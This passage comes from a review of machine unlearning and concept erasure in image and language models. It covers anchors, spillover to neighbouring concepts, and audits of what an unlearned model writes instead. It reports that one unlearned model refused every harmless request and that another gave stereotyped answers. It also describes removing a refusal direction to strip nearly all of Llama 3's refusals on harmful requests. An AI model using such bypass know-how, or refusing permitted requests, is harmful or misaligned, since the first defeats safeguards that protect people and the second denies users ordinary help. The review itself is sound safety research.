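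They tried this on nine objects with an existing erasure method called SPEED. The table shows how often an automatic classifier still recognised each kind of concept in the images, averaged over the nine erasures.

| Anchor | Removed concept | Its synonyms | Its neighbours | Unrelated concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| Fixed, such as "sky" or "ground" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
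| Sibling | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

The averages conceal large differences between concepts. With an empty prompt as the anchor, the model still generated a recognisable cat 85% of the time when asked for one, and a dog 97.5% of the time, but a banana only 6% of the time. So the anchor is a poor predictor of the output when training stops well short of it, and the best prediction for a cat prompt after erasure would still have been a cat. Zhang and colleagues also found that the choice of anchor has less predictable effects on broad concepts such as "dog" than on narrow ones such as "corgi".

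These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the sibling anchor, because the method also protects other siblings. The comparison also lacks a truly general anchor, since "sky" is not a category that includes cats, as "dog" includes English springers. The gain was smaller for celebrities. With SPEED, a detector still recognised 12.7% of the erased people, down from 24.2% with the anchor "a person". With another erasure method, MACE, the share fell from 2.5% to 1.6%, but the combined score for erasing and preserving was slightly worse.

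One of their examples does show the substitute. After MACE with a sibling anchor, the model drew a recognisable dog of another breed, because the method had picked a neighbouring concept as the replacement. With the fixed anchor, the image's structure was badly degraded.

### Prompts that don't name the concept

The first term of the objective covers only the inputs used in training. *RealEra* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) shows that other inputs can still produce the erased concept instead of a substitute. After MACE had erased "airplane", the prompt "Antonov An-225 Mriya stunning take off from the airport" still produced an airplane. After an earlier method had erased Tom Cruise's name, a request for a still from *Mission Impossible* could bring him back.

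To fix this, they also redirect points near the concept. They add small random changes to the vector for "airplane" and train the model to send the resulting points to the anchor, while keeping points further out where they were. Sending every nearby point to exactly the same anchor damaged the images, so they let the points land anywhere in a small region around it. The anchor then better predicts what the model generates from indirect prompts, but it also replaces neighbouring concepts, including some a user might want to keep.

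*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also uses a semantic graph, but to decide which words to cut from the prompt. It links words with similar vectors, finds the cluster around the target, and removes the words in that cluster. It chooses no anchor and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The image then depends on the remaining words, so they are the best guide to the substitute.

Erasing Snoopy lowered a score for how well images match the name from 28.6 to 16.9, a lower score than any of the four comparison methods reached. Images of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu didn't change by the usual measure, presumably because the method left those prompts as they were. Without the step that limits the cluster, the method also ruined pictures of other characters. Removing a painter's style was less complete, and the score for Van Gogh fell from 29.0 to 23.3.

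### Pushing activations in a chosen direction

In a language model, the anchor can also be a direction in the internal activations. Representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU, pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a target vector and holds those for ordinary text in place. In the usual version, the target is a random vector, chosen once. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, asked what happens if the vector stands for something. Their main method minimises

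$$\big\|h_\theta(x)-\big(h_o(x)+k\,v\big)\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\big\|h_\theta(x')-h_o(x')\big\|^2$$

averaged over texts $x$ from the forget set and $x'$ from the retain set. Here $h$ is the activation in an early layer, $v$ is the concept vector and $k$ sets how far to push. As in the general form, the first term redirects and the second preserves.

To get a vector for French, the researchers took prompts that ask the model to finish a sentence, with and without an instruction to answer in French. They trained a simple classifier to tell apart the model's activations on the two sets of prompts, and used the classifier's weights as the vector. They then trained Zephyr-7B to unlearn the WMDP material and gave it ordinary English sentences to finish, with no instruction about language. The table shows the share of replies in which a language detector found each language.

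| Direction | French | Spanish | Japanese | Vietnamese | WMDP | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 22% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Random | 23% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 25.8% | 55.4% |
| French | 51% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 26.1% | 52.5% |
| Spanish | 19% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% | 51.9% |
| Japanese | 12% | 11% | 50% | 0% | 25.1% | 55.1% |
| Vietnamese | 11% | 11% | 0% | 62% | 25.5% | 51.4% |

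All five directions brought the WMDP score close to chance, but each language direction increased the use of only its own language. The original model's 22% for French and Spanish probably means the detector mistook some English for them, so Japanese and Vietnamese are the clearer cases. Nobody would have predicted a switch to Vietnamese from a list of concepts related to virology or hacking.

With a direction for refusal, Llama 3 8B refused 100% of the harmless requests in the test, up from 3.8%. With a direction for naming capitals, Zephyr gave the right capital for 69.0% of countries when the prompt didn't say what to do with the country's name, up from 24.6%. The reverse procedure, which removes a direction from the activations, lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%.

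A random vector has no such theme because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to any given concept. Dang and colleagues prove that the cosine between them lies within $\pm\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

$$1-2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is between −0.05 and 0.05 at least 98.8% of the time.

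A random direction can still cause harm. After one run of unlearning with a random vector, Mistral-7B was asked to label positive film reviews as "positive" or "negative", and it gave neither answer for 93.2% of them. The direction also has to stay fixed during training. When the researchers drew a new random vector at every step, the pushes cancelled out and the model forgot almost nothing.

These side behaviours are mostly spillover, because they appeared on everyday sentences and harmless requests, which the removal did not target. They probably spread because the retain set was Wikipedia text, which does little to preserve the model's behaviour on other kinds of prompts. The model would probably also write in Vietnamese about the dangerous topics, since the training was strongest on those, but testing this would require open-ended questions from the forget set.

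### Deleting the code for "Julien"

Some methods remove an internal component without choosing a replacement, which should be when its neighbours are most likely to take over. In *CodeUnlearn*, Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) tried this with T5-small, a small language model that they trained to translate books from English to French. They inserted a "codebook" of 25,000 vectors, called codes, in the middle of the network. The network replaces each activation at that point with the sum of the eight codes most similar to it, and later layers receive only this sum.

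To remove the name "Julien", they collected 500 sentences containing it and made copies with other names. They then deleted the codes that appeared significantly more often with "Julien". One test sentence says that Julien, not in the least intimidated, resumed his narrative. The word that replaced "Julien" depended on how many codes they had deleted.

| Codes deleted | Who or what resumed the narrative |
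| --- | --- |
| 0 | Julien |
| 16 | je ("I") |
| 52 | le temps ("time") |
| 133 | M. Rochester |

With the best codes gone, the network falls back on the next most similar ones, which Wu and colleagues note can mean something quite different. Neither "I" nor "time" is close in meaning to a man's name, so the nearest code in this network was evidently not the nearest in meaning. A forecast based on people's judgements of similarity would therefore have failed.

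"M. Rochester", however, is a man's name, probably the character in *Jane Eyre*, so it counts as a coordinate error. The same model produced a neighbour after the heaviest of the three deletions and unrelated words after the lighter ones. When the target was "love", "to love him" became "to receive him" after 52 deletions, and then a phrase meaning roughly "to put him in order". No neighbour such as "like" appeared, and the deletion also made translations of sentences with "like" worse.

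This is a weak counterexample to the simple form of the neighbour hypothesis, because it consists of a few sentences from a small model that translated poorly even before the deletions. The largest deletion tried for "Julien", 255 codes, also erased about two thirds of the training gain on a standard translation score for sentences that don't mention him, so some of the odd words may come from general damage. In the first translation, the verb still has the form that goes with "he", so the deletion may have removed the name but not the information that a name belonged there.

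### When the method is the better guide

The most direct way to forecast what a redirected model will produce is to replace the removed concept with the anchor in the prompt and run the original model many times. If the anchor is "dog", the original model's pictures show which breeds it generates by default, and those should be the common substitutes for an English springer. A developer can't predict from a list of the springer's neighbours whether to expect a spaniel, a generic dog or an empty field.

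This forecast works only if the developer discloses the anchor, training brings the model close to it, and the prompt resembles the training prompts. The second condition wasn't met when erased cats still looked like cats, and the third wasn't met in the Antonov example. When the anchor is a direction rather than a concept, the forecast covers how the model will answer, such as in a particular language or with a refusal, but not the content of the answer.

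When no replacement has been chosen, the removed concept's neighbourhood and the original model's probabilities are still the best starting point for a forecast, with the warning from "Julien" that concepts close together inside the network may not be close in meaning. Forecasts based on the neighbourhood and forecasts based on a chosen replacement will agree more often if developers follow the advice to use siblings as anchors. In that case, an auditor who finds that an altered model draws Clumber spaniels when asked for English springers can't tell from the pictures whether a developer chose that replacement or the model defaulted to a neighbouring concept.

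Erasing the same concept with several anchors would separate the two explanations. Bui and colleagues have already done this with seven anchors for each of five concepts. Their classifier could count how often the images that these models produce for the erased concept show the anchor and how often they show some other neighbour. These counts would give the first proper measurement of how far the choice of anchor overrides the neighbourhood.

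## Whether semantic distance forecasts spillover

Spillover can change which answer a network substitutes for a removed concept. If removing "zebra" also damages "horse", the network becomes less able to answer "horse" for a zebra. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's best alternatives for a zebra are "horse" at 6% and "donkey" at 2%. If the removal affects neither, "horse" stays three times as likely as "donkey". If it also lowers the logit for "horse" by 1.5, the ratio falls to $3e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.67, and "donkey" becomes the more likely answer.

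The concepts closest to the removed one may be its most natural replacements, but the removal may also damage them most. The network could then substitute a concept slightly further away than the nearest one. How much this matters depends on how quickly spillover fades with semantic distance.

### Measuring spillover at a thousand distances

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built a tool that measures this. For any concept $c$, they define the change in knowledge as

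$$\Delta(c) = U(\theta,c) - U(\theta',c)$$

where $U$ is a model's score on questions about $c$, $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ the altered one. The semantic distance $d(c,c')$ can be any non-negative number that expresses how far $c'$ is from $c$, and it needn't be the same in both directions. The ripple effect at distance $x$ from the removed concept $c$ is the average change over all concepts at that distance:

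$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\,c':\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\Delta(c')\big]$$

If distance forecasts spillover, a plot of $R$ against $x$ should start high and fall towards zero.

They applied the tool to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that several of the unlearning studies above used. Rinberg and colleagues took the 1,273 biology questions, whose subjects include anthrax, smallpox and nerve agents, and proceeded in four steps:

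1. A language model named the topic of each question, which gave 584 different topics.
2. A text-encoding model turned the articles of the English Wikipedia into vectors. For each topic, the researchers retrieved the 1,000 most similar articles and used an article's place in that ranking as its distance.
3. A language model extracted facts from each article and wrote five questions about them, with four options each.
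4. The original and altered models answered the questions.

The resulting test has 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics. The ranking for influenza B virus gives an idea of what the distances mean.

| Approximate distance | Examples of articles |
| --- | --- |
| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
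| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | Berkeley DB (a database program), lists of films |

Rank is a poor measure of absolute closeness. Wikipedia has so many articles related to influenza that the 400th nearest may still be relevant, while the 50th nearest to a thinly covered subject may not be. Words with two meanings also distort the ranking. The nearest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide, was about a music album of the same name, and "Blood orange" came sixth.

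The researchers also asked crowd workers which of two articles was closer to a topic. The workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one article was among the ten nearest and the other was far away. When both were far away, agreement was no better than chance. The distances can therefore be used to sort articles into broad bands, but not to rank them finely.

### The shape of the curves

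Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct, including gradient difference, RMU, a version of RMU with adversarial training, and ELM, Gandikota and colleagues' method of imitating a novice. With every method, accuracy was lowest near the removed topics and generally recovered with distance, though some loss remained beyond distance 50.

The methods differed greatly in how much damage they did. Gradient difference and TAR, which is designed to make a removal hard to undo, cut accuracy at distance 1 by more than 25% relative to the original model, and accuracy stayed much lower at every distance. The adversarial version of RMU and representation rerouting did less damage. Representation rerouting, which pushes the activations for unwanted text towards unrelated directions, left accuracy on distant topics almost unchanged.

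The choice of model seemed to matter less, since ELM produced nearly identical curves for models in four families. The length of training mattered more. Accuracy fell steadily as RMU training went on, whereas with ELM it fell and then partly recovered. Methods that removed more near the target also tended to do more damage at distances 50 and 500. Distance therefore helps predict which topics will lose more accuracy, but predicting how much they will lose also requires knowing the method and the length of training.

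Part of the damage at large distances may come from how the test counts articles. The developers of these models removed hundreds of hazardous topics together, but the test measures distance from one topic at a time. An article that is the fifth neighbour of one removed topic and the 900th of another therefore counts at both distances. On average, each question appears at nearly eight distances. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would avoid this, but Rinberg and colleagues chose the simpler average.

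The answer key is also uneven, with C correct for 44.1% of the questions and A for only 10.2%. A model that always chose C would therefore score far above the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers argue this doesn't affect the curves, because both models answer the same questions. But that holds only if unlearning doesn't change which letter a model tends to choose when it guesses.

Surprisingly, the altered models did badly on the WMDP questions but much better on the generated questions at distance 1, their nearest neighbours. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods often suppress particular questions rather than the underlying concepts. If so, the nearest neighbours usually remain available as substitutes.

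However, the two sets of questions differ in more than distance. WMDP's questions cover specialised hazardous knowledge, while the generated questions cover facts from an encyclopedia. The crowd workers did about equally well on generated questions at all distances, so the quality of those questions probably doesn't decline with distance, but this doesn't show that they are as hard as WMDP's.

### Forecasting damage before the removal

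These curves describe damage after it has happened, but Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict it in *PreUnlearn*. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They removed each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

The table shows the average effect of gradient ascent on Llama. A perplexity ratio of 2 means the model's perplexity on the text doubled. The last two columns come from multiple-choice questions about the passages.

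| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Damage decreased with distance by both measures, but accuracy changed much less than perplexity. Outside the forget set, accuracy fell by 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.8 points on other topics, so closeness to the removed material made little difference. This suggests that neighbouring knowledge remains largely usable, even after a method as crude as gradient ascent.

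Su and colleagues set out to predict the damage to a set of passages $e$ relative to the damage to the forget set $f$:

$$\rho = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

PPL is perplexity. $\rho = 0$ means no spillover, and $\rho = 1$ means performance degraded as much on $e$ as on the forget set. Using the averages in the table, $\rho$ is about 0.78 for passages on the same topic and 0.52 for the others.

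The forecast used 80 measurements that can be made without an unlearned model, such as the distance between the average vectors of the two sets, the length of the passages and the variety of their vocabulary. The researchers fitted it on some topics and tested it on forget sets from a topic left out of the fitting. The distance between the averages was the strongest single predictor. To see how much such distances can predict, the researchers made a second forecast for Llama from the average vectors alone. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage, which would be 1 if the forecast ranked every case correctly.

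| Method | Average vectors only | All measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Semantic distance thus provides much of the usable information, but the forecasts still leave a lot unexplained. Their exact accuracy is uncertain because the same paper also reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, which are hard to reconcile with 0.59.

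Other studies, which measure distance inside the model, also find more damage close to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that answers to retained questions changed more when the questions were closer to the forget set. In *GONE* (2026), the probability of the right answer differed by 10% between the most and least similar quarters of the retained facts, a modest effect. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* warns that standard benchmarks can miss such losses altogether.

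Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones. This comparison excludes changes that leaving out the data would have caused anyway. After they removed the digit 9 from a network that reads handwritten digits, the digits closest to 9 in the network's representations lost the most accuracy. They also worked out why in a simple linear model. If gradient ascent removes one example with representation $x_f$, the extra error on a retained example $x_q$ is roughly proportional to

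$$(x_q \cdot x_f)^2$$

An example at right angles to the removed one suffers almost no extra error. Doubling the product quadruples it.

Some of this damage may be unavoidable. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition under which no single training step can both forget enough and preserve enough, and a developer can check for it before starting. The extreme case is when the forget set and the retain set are identical.

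### Similarity of gradients

Closeness in meaning may predict spillover only because related facts tend to depend on the same weights in the same way. Gradients measure that dependence more directly. The gradient $g_D$ of a set of examples $D$ is the direction in which a change of weights raises the loss on those examples fastest. One step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$ moves the weights by $\eta\,g_F$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses the standard approximation that the loss on $D$ then changes by

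$$\Delta L_D \approx \eta\; g_F \cdot g_D$$

In an invented model with two weights, a forget-set gradient of (3, 1) and a learning rate of 0.01, one step of gradient ascent on the forget set raises the loss on a retained fact with gradient (2, 0) by 0.06, and on one with gradient (0, 1) by 0.01. It lowers the loss on a fact with gradient (−1, 2) by 0.01. Each change is the learning rate times the dot product of the fact's gradient and the forget-set gradient. The similarity term in Ren and Sutherland's formula works the same way, carrying the effect of training on one input over to another.

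The formula doesn't require the two facts to be alike in meaning, though in practice they often are. *UIPE* (2025) reports that when a model can infer one fact from another, their gradients often point in similar directions. But a logical connection doesn't guarantee that a change to one fact will carry over to the other. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the editing of single facts, where related facts should also change, and found that most methods still handle the related facts poorly.

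Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, compared closeness in gradients with two other kinds of closeness. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on private details, such as email addresses, from about 500,000 emails of the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had published. They then made the model unlearn only some of those details and measured what happened to the rest.

Before unlearning, the model gave the right private detail for 14.5% of direct questions. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the details, this fell to 0.49% for those details and 0.43% for the rest, so the removal spread almost completely. This spillover is welcome because a developer can rarely list every private detail in the training data. But the removal was shallow, and after brief further training on 50 examples, the model gave more than half of the details in both groups.

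To see which unlisted details the model forgot most, Chen and colleagues gave each a forgetting score, the fall in the logarithm of its probability. They compared this score with three measures of how close the detail was to the listed ones:

- The similarity of gradients, calculated as a dot product.
- The cosine similarity of internal representations.
- The closeness of the people concerned in the network of who had emailed whom.

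| Measure of closeness | Correlation with forgetting |
| --- | --- |
| Gradients, with gradient ascent | 0.73 |
| Gradients, with NPO | 0.55 |
| Internal representations, best layer | 0.36 |
| Email network | −0.05 |

A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about 53% of the variation in forgetting, and a correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13%. The email network did not predict forgetting. One of the people with the strongest links to the forget set had a forgetting score of −3.74, which means that person's address became more probable after unlearning. Internal representations had no useful correlation with forgetting in the first layer, and a useful correlation began to appear only around layer 16 of 28.

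This is good evidence that explicit relations between people don't determine which private details a model forgets together, but weaker evidence against semantic distance as a predictor of spillover. Colleagues who often write to each other needn't have similar email addresses, so the network of relations doesn't measure similarity in meaning. All the questions also followed the same template, which may have left little variation in meaning to detect.

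The comparison also favours gradients because the dot product takes account of a gradient's length as well as its direction, while the cosine ignores length. A detail with a long gradient is sensitive to many changes in the weights, so it can score highly without being closely related to the forget set. Using the cosine for both would show how much of the advantage comes from direction. The 0.73 is also not directly comparable with Su and colleagues' 0.54, since one forecast concerns single private details and the other whole sets of passages.

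Still, gradients have the clearer theoretical link to spillover, and a developer can compute them before unlearning. But the formula is exact only for a very small step, and the gradients can change over thousands of steps, which might be why the correlation isn't higher.

### When refusals disappear

A developer can also unlearn a behaviour, and spillover then affects how a model acts. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) unlearned refusals in two language models, Mistral and Qwen, each with about seven billion weights. In each run they targeted one domain, either cybersecurity or safety (meaning physical safety), and measured the effect on seven domains.

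The table shows the percentage of test prompts that each model refused. For bias and toxicity, it shows the percentage of replies without biased or toxic content, because a model can answer those prompts acceptably without refusing.

| Domain | Mistral, original | After safety | After cyber | Qwen, original | After safety | After cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 94.0 | 36.6 | 64.0 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 91.0 |
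| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 94.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 71.0 | 100 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 32.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 23.7 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 24.6 |

Unlearning on safety had wide effects. In Mistral, the bias score fell from 96.5 to 39.5. Refusals on cybersecurity fell from 67 to 10, a drop of 85%, while refusals on safety, the domain the researchers had targeted, fell by only 61%. Spillover can therefore be larger than the intended effect, which would not happen if the effect always weakened with semantic distance from the target.

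The effects also differed by direction. In Qwen, unlearning on safety cut cybersecurity refusals by 80 points, while unlearning on cybersecurity cut safety refusals by only 7. As with erased concepts in image generators, distance alone can't explain this difference.

Where the altered Qwen lost its original replies to prompts about bias, it gave stereotyped answers instead. One prompt asked which of two friends was a religious extremist, without evidence that either was. The original model declined to label either friend, but the altered model chose one because of that friend's religion. The altered model's training had concerned physical safety, so a list of topics related to the removed refusals would not have led anyone to expect a stereotype.

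### Concept vectors and what they predict

Mushtaq and colleagues then tested whether internal similarity could have predicted which domains would be harmed. For each domain, they ran 200 prompts through the original model and recorded the activations at the last token. They subtracted the average activation and used the direction of greatest variation as the concept vector. They then computed the cosine similarity between the vector for safety or cybersecurity and the activations for prompts from the other domains.

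They made the comparison at layer 5 because earlier work suggested that a model's early to middle layers determine whether it refuses. In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to safety prompts, while the safety vector overlapped with all the other domains. This fits the table, where unlearning on cybersecurity mainly reduced refusals on safety, and unlearning on safety affected nearly every domain.

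But this is a weak test of prediction. There were only two interventions and two models, and the researchers compared the similarities with the damage after they had seen both. They describe a correlation but give no coefficient. Unlearning on safety also cut Mistral's bias score by 57 points but its toxicity score by only 3.5, although the safety vector overlapped with both. A forecast would have had to predict that difference.

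The vectors may not represent the concepts they are named after. The direction in which cybersecurity prompts vary most reflects how those prompts differ from one another, which may be in length or style, and doesn't necessarily separate them from prompts about other subjects.

A simpler possible explanation for the wide spillover is that all domains share one mechanism for refusing, so damage to it could spread however different the subjects are. Mushtaq and colleagues note that earlier work found a single direction can control refusal in many domains. Dang and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since removing one direction nearly ended Llama 3's refusals. The narrower effects of unlearning on cybersecurity suggest that the domains don't fully share a mechanism.

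Adding examples of proper refusals from the affected domains to the training data partly reversed the losses. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals returned to 69.5%, slightly above the original level, but its bias score recovered only to 56.5. The choice of retain set can therefore change which domains get worse, even though the distances in the original model stay the same.

### Refusals written as code

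In an early attempt to make Qwen unlearn its safety refusals, the model kept refusing, but in computer code. When asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, the original model said never to do so, while the altered model wrote a short Python function that returned "False" and explained that the answer was always "False". When asked about stepping in front of a truck, the altered model wrote a program that called a function for avoiding dangerous situations. When asked about putting a fork in a wall socket, it produced the error page a web server sends when a visitor lacks permission to view something.

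The first of these replies means the same as the sentence it replaced, so it belongs with the rewordings that often appear when training suppresses one version of an answer. The web page is a stranger replacement because it forbids something other than what the user asked about. A ranking of refusals by meaning might have included "No, that would be dangerous", but probably not a server error.

Mushtaq and colleagues point out that others had already observed Qwen models turning to code in a different kind of training. Knowing this tendency would have given a better chance of predicting the substitute than knowing only which sentences were closest to the original refusal. Similarly, recently practised words predicted some patients' errors better than similarity did.

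### Forecasts of the substitute itself

Su and colleagues tested their forecasts on topics left out of the fitting, but they forecast the amount of damage. None of these studies, or the earlier ones on patients, lesions and unlearning, predicted a particular substitute and then counted how often it appeared. The literature is large, so it may contain an exception.

Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the couch images from an image classifier's training data. A retrained network still recognised 47.4% of the deleted couches, because it had learned what couches look like from the other half. They then trained a much smaller network on only the retained images closest to the deleted ones. It recognised 47.9% of the deleted couches, compared with 0.3% for a small network trained on random images and none for one trained on the most distant images.

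A model of the neighbourhood that needs little compute closely reproduced how often a retrained network would still label images "couch". Much of this success probably came from the remaining couches, which would be among the closest images but rare in a random selection. The figures also don't show whether the two networks gave the same wrong labels to the couches they missed, which a forecast of substitutes would need to get right.

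Two earlier results also don't show that semantic distance forecasts spillover. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used the retrained networks themselves to identify the nearest class, and Razin and colleagues' score for likelihood displacement doesn't predict which answer will become more likely.

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP would make a proper test fairly easy, because the wrong option an unlearned model picks is its substitute for the right one. Before the removal, researchers could rank the three wrong options by closeness in meaning to the right one, and separately by the probability the original model gives them. They could then count how often the top option in each ranking is the one the unlearned model picks when it gets the question wrong. Random guessing would match a third of the time. They would have to shuffle the options so that a bias toward one letter isn't mistaken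 for a preference for options close in meaning.

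## Checking replacement behaviour after safety unlearning

Developers often judge safety unlearning with multiple-choice tests. A wrong answer on such a test shows only which of the listed options the model ranked highest, not what it would write if a user asked about the subject in their own words.

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer makes a model unlearn facts about the planets. Four methods all lower the score on a four-option planet quiz to chance, about 25%. The four models could still behave very differently when asked in free text which planet is the largest.

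| Type of answer | Example | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish | "ring ring ring ring" | The damage may extend to other subjects |
| Confident wrong answer | "Saturn" | The user believes it |
| Reworded correct answer | "The gas giant with the Great Red Spot" | The knowledge is still available |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss that" | The model may also refuse harmless questions about moons |

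If the subject were dangerous, the reworded answer would be the worst of the four, because it would mean the removal had failed. A confident wrong answer could mislead someone with a legitimate need, such as a safety officer, and the neighbouring concept it names may also be dangerous. A refusal may be good enough. Ren and colleagues point out that data protection law may require real removal, while suppression may be enough to keep harmful knowledge out of a model's answers.

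Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found a real case of the first type. A model unlearned with NPO scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions, which looks like a clean removal. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, but when they offered no options, it wrote gibberish. Someone who ran only the five-option test would have expected the model to say it didn't know. The researchers also warn that a model can pick a wrong option and still reveal hazardous knowledge in its explanation.

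An average score near chance can also hide surviving knowledge. A model that reliably answers a tenth of the questions correctly and gets a sixth of the rest right scores 25%, which is chance for four-option questions.

### An audit in seven steps

The evidence on substitutes suggests a more thorough check. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and some steps have better evidence than others.

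1. **Record the original model's likely answers.** Before the removal, ask it each test question many times and note how often each answer comes up. Because of the squeezing effect, the likeliest alternatives tend to gain probability first.
2. **List the neighbours by several distance measures.** These could be people's judgements, a sentence encoder, the model's internal representations and its gradients. The measures can disagree, as when retrained classifiers put beavers closest to shrews rather than otters.
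3. **Write down the expected substitutes before looking.** The forecast should include how common each type of answer will be, and it should take account of the removal method, which explained why one classifier called automobiles birds. No unlearning experiment supports writing the forecast down first. The reason for it is ordinary caution, since almost any wrong answer can look like a neighbour afterwards.
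4. **Collect free-form answers, with many samples per question.** The results of Reisizadeh and colleagues are the main evidence for this step.
5. **Sort the answers by type.** A single leakage score can't separate a refusal from gibberish. The people or models doing the sorting shouldn't see the forecast.
6. **Compare with a model that never had the material, if one exists.** Some classifiers passed the usual unlearning tests but failed the nearest-class test, which only a comparison with retrained networks could reveal.
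7. **Search outside the forecast.** A list of neighbours would have missed the stereotyped answers that appeared after Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals about physical safety.

### What a single answer misses

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer every time. Deployed models usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so they will eventually give low-probability answers that never appear in a greedy test.

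Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with a score they call leak@k. They give each answer a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for how much of the removed information it reveals, and take the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ samples:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big]$$

If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and $c$ out of $n$ collected answers leak, the estimate for one question is

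$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose 4 answers out of 200 leak. If we pick answers at random from those 200 without repeats, the chance of getting at least one leak is 2% with one answer, about 50% with 32 and 98% with 128. A developer who tried the question once would probably see nothing wrong.

The researchers collected 200 answers to each question about the invented authors in TOFU, after making Llama 3.2 1B unlearn a tenth of those authors. The table shows the results of sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities. An answer counts as a leak if a separate language model judges that a reader could infer the right answer from it. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and LoUK trains a small add-on to the model.

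| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Judging methods by one sample can also rank them in the wrong order. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO on a single sample, but slightly more often over 128 samples.

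The retrained model's row is the most important one for an auditor. That model was never trained on the forgotten authors, yet it answered most questions correctly at least once in 128 samples, because a model that guesses often enough is sometimes correct. Similarly, a test based on BBC news stories asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer was 669. A model retrained without the story produced a meaningless string of codes under greedy decoding, but one of its 64 samples gave 669, presumably as a guess. So a right answer among many samples doesn't prove that knowledge survived. The auditor has to check whether right answers appear more often than they would in a model that never learned the fact.

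By that standard, the best score in the table, 4.1%, looks oddly low. It belongs to RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, which repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. The resulting model avoids the right answers far more than an ignorant model would. That may be exactly what a developer wants for dangerous knowledge, but leak@k doesn't measure what the model writes instead.

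The greedy answers to the bus question show that the substitutes can be strange. After unlearning with gradient difference, the model's output was "The BBC is not responsible for the content of external sites." After BLUR-NPO, it produced the start of a prayer. The BBC sentence often appears on BBC pages, so it probably had a high likelihood in that context, even though it isn't close in meaning to a bus number.

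Measured leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more samples when they restricted the model to its most probable tokens. An audit should therefore use the settings that users will have, or the least restrictive ones they can choose.

### Sorting the answers

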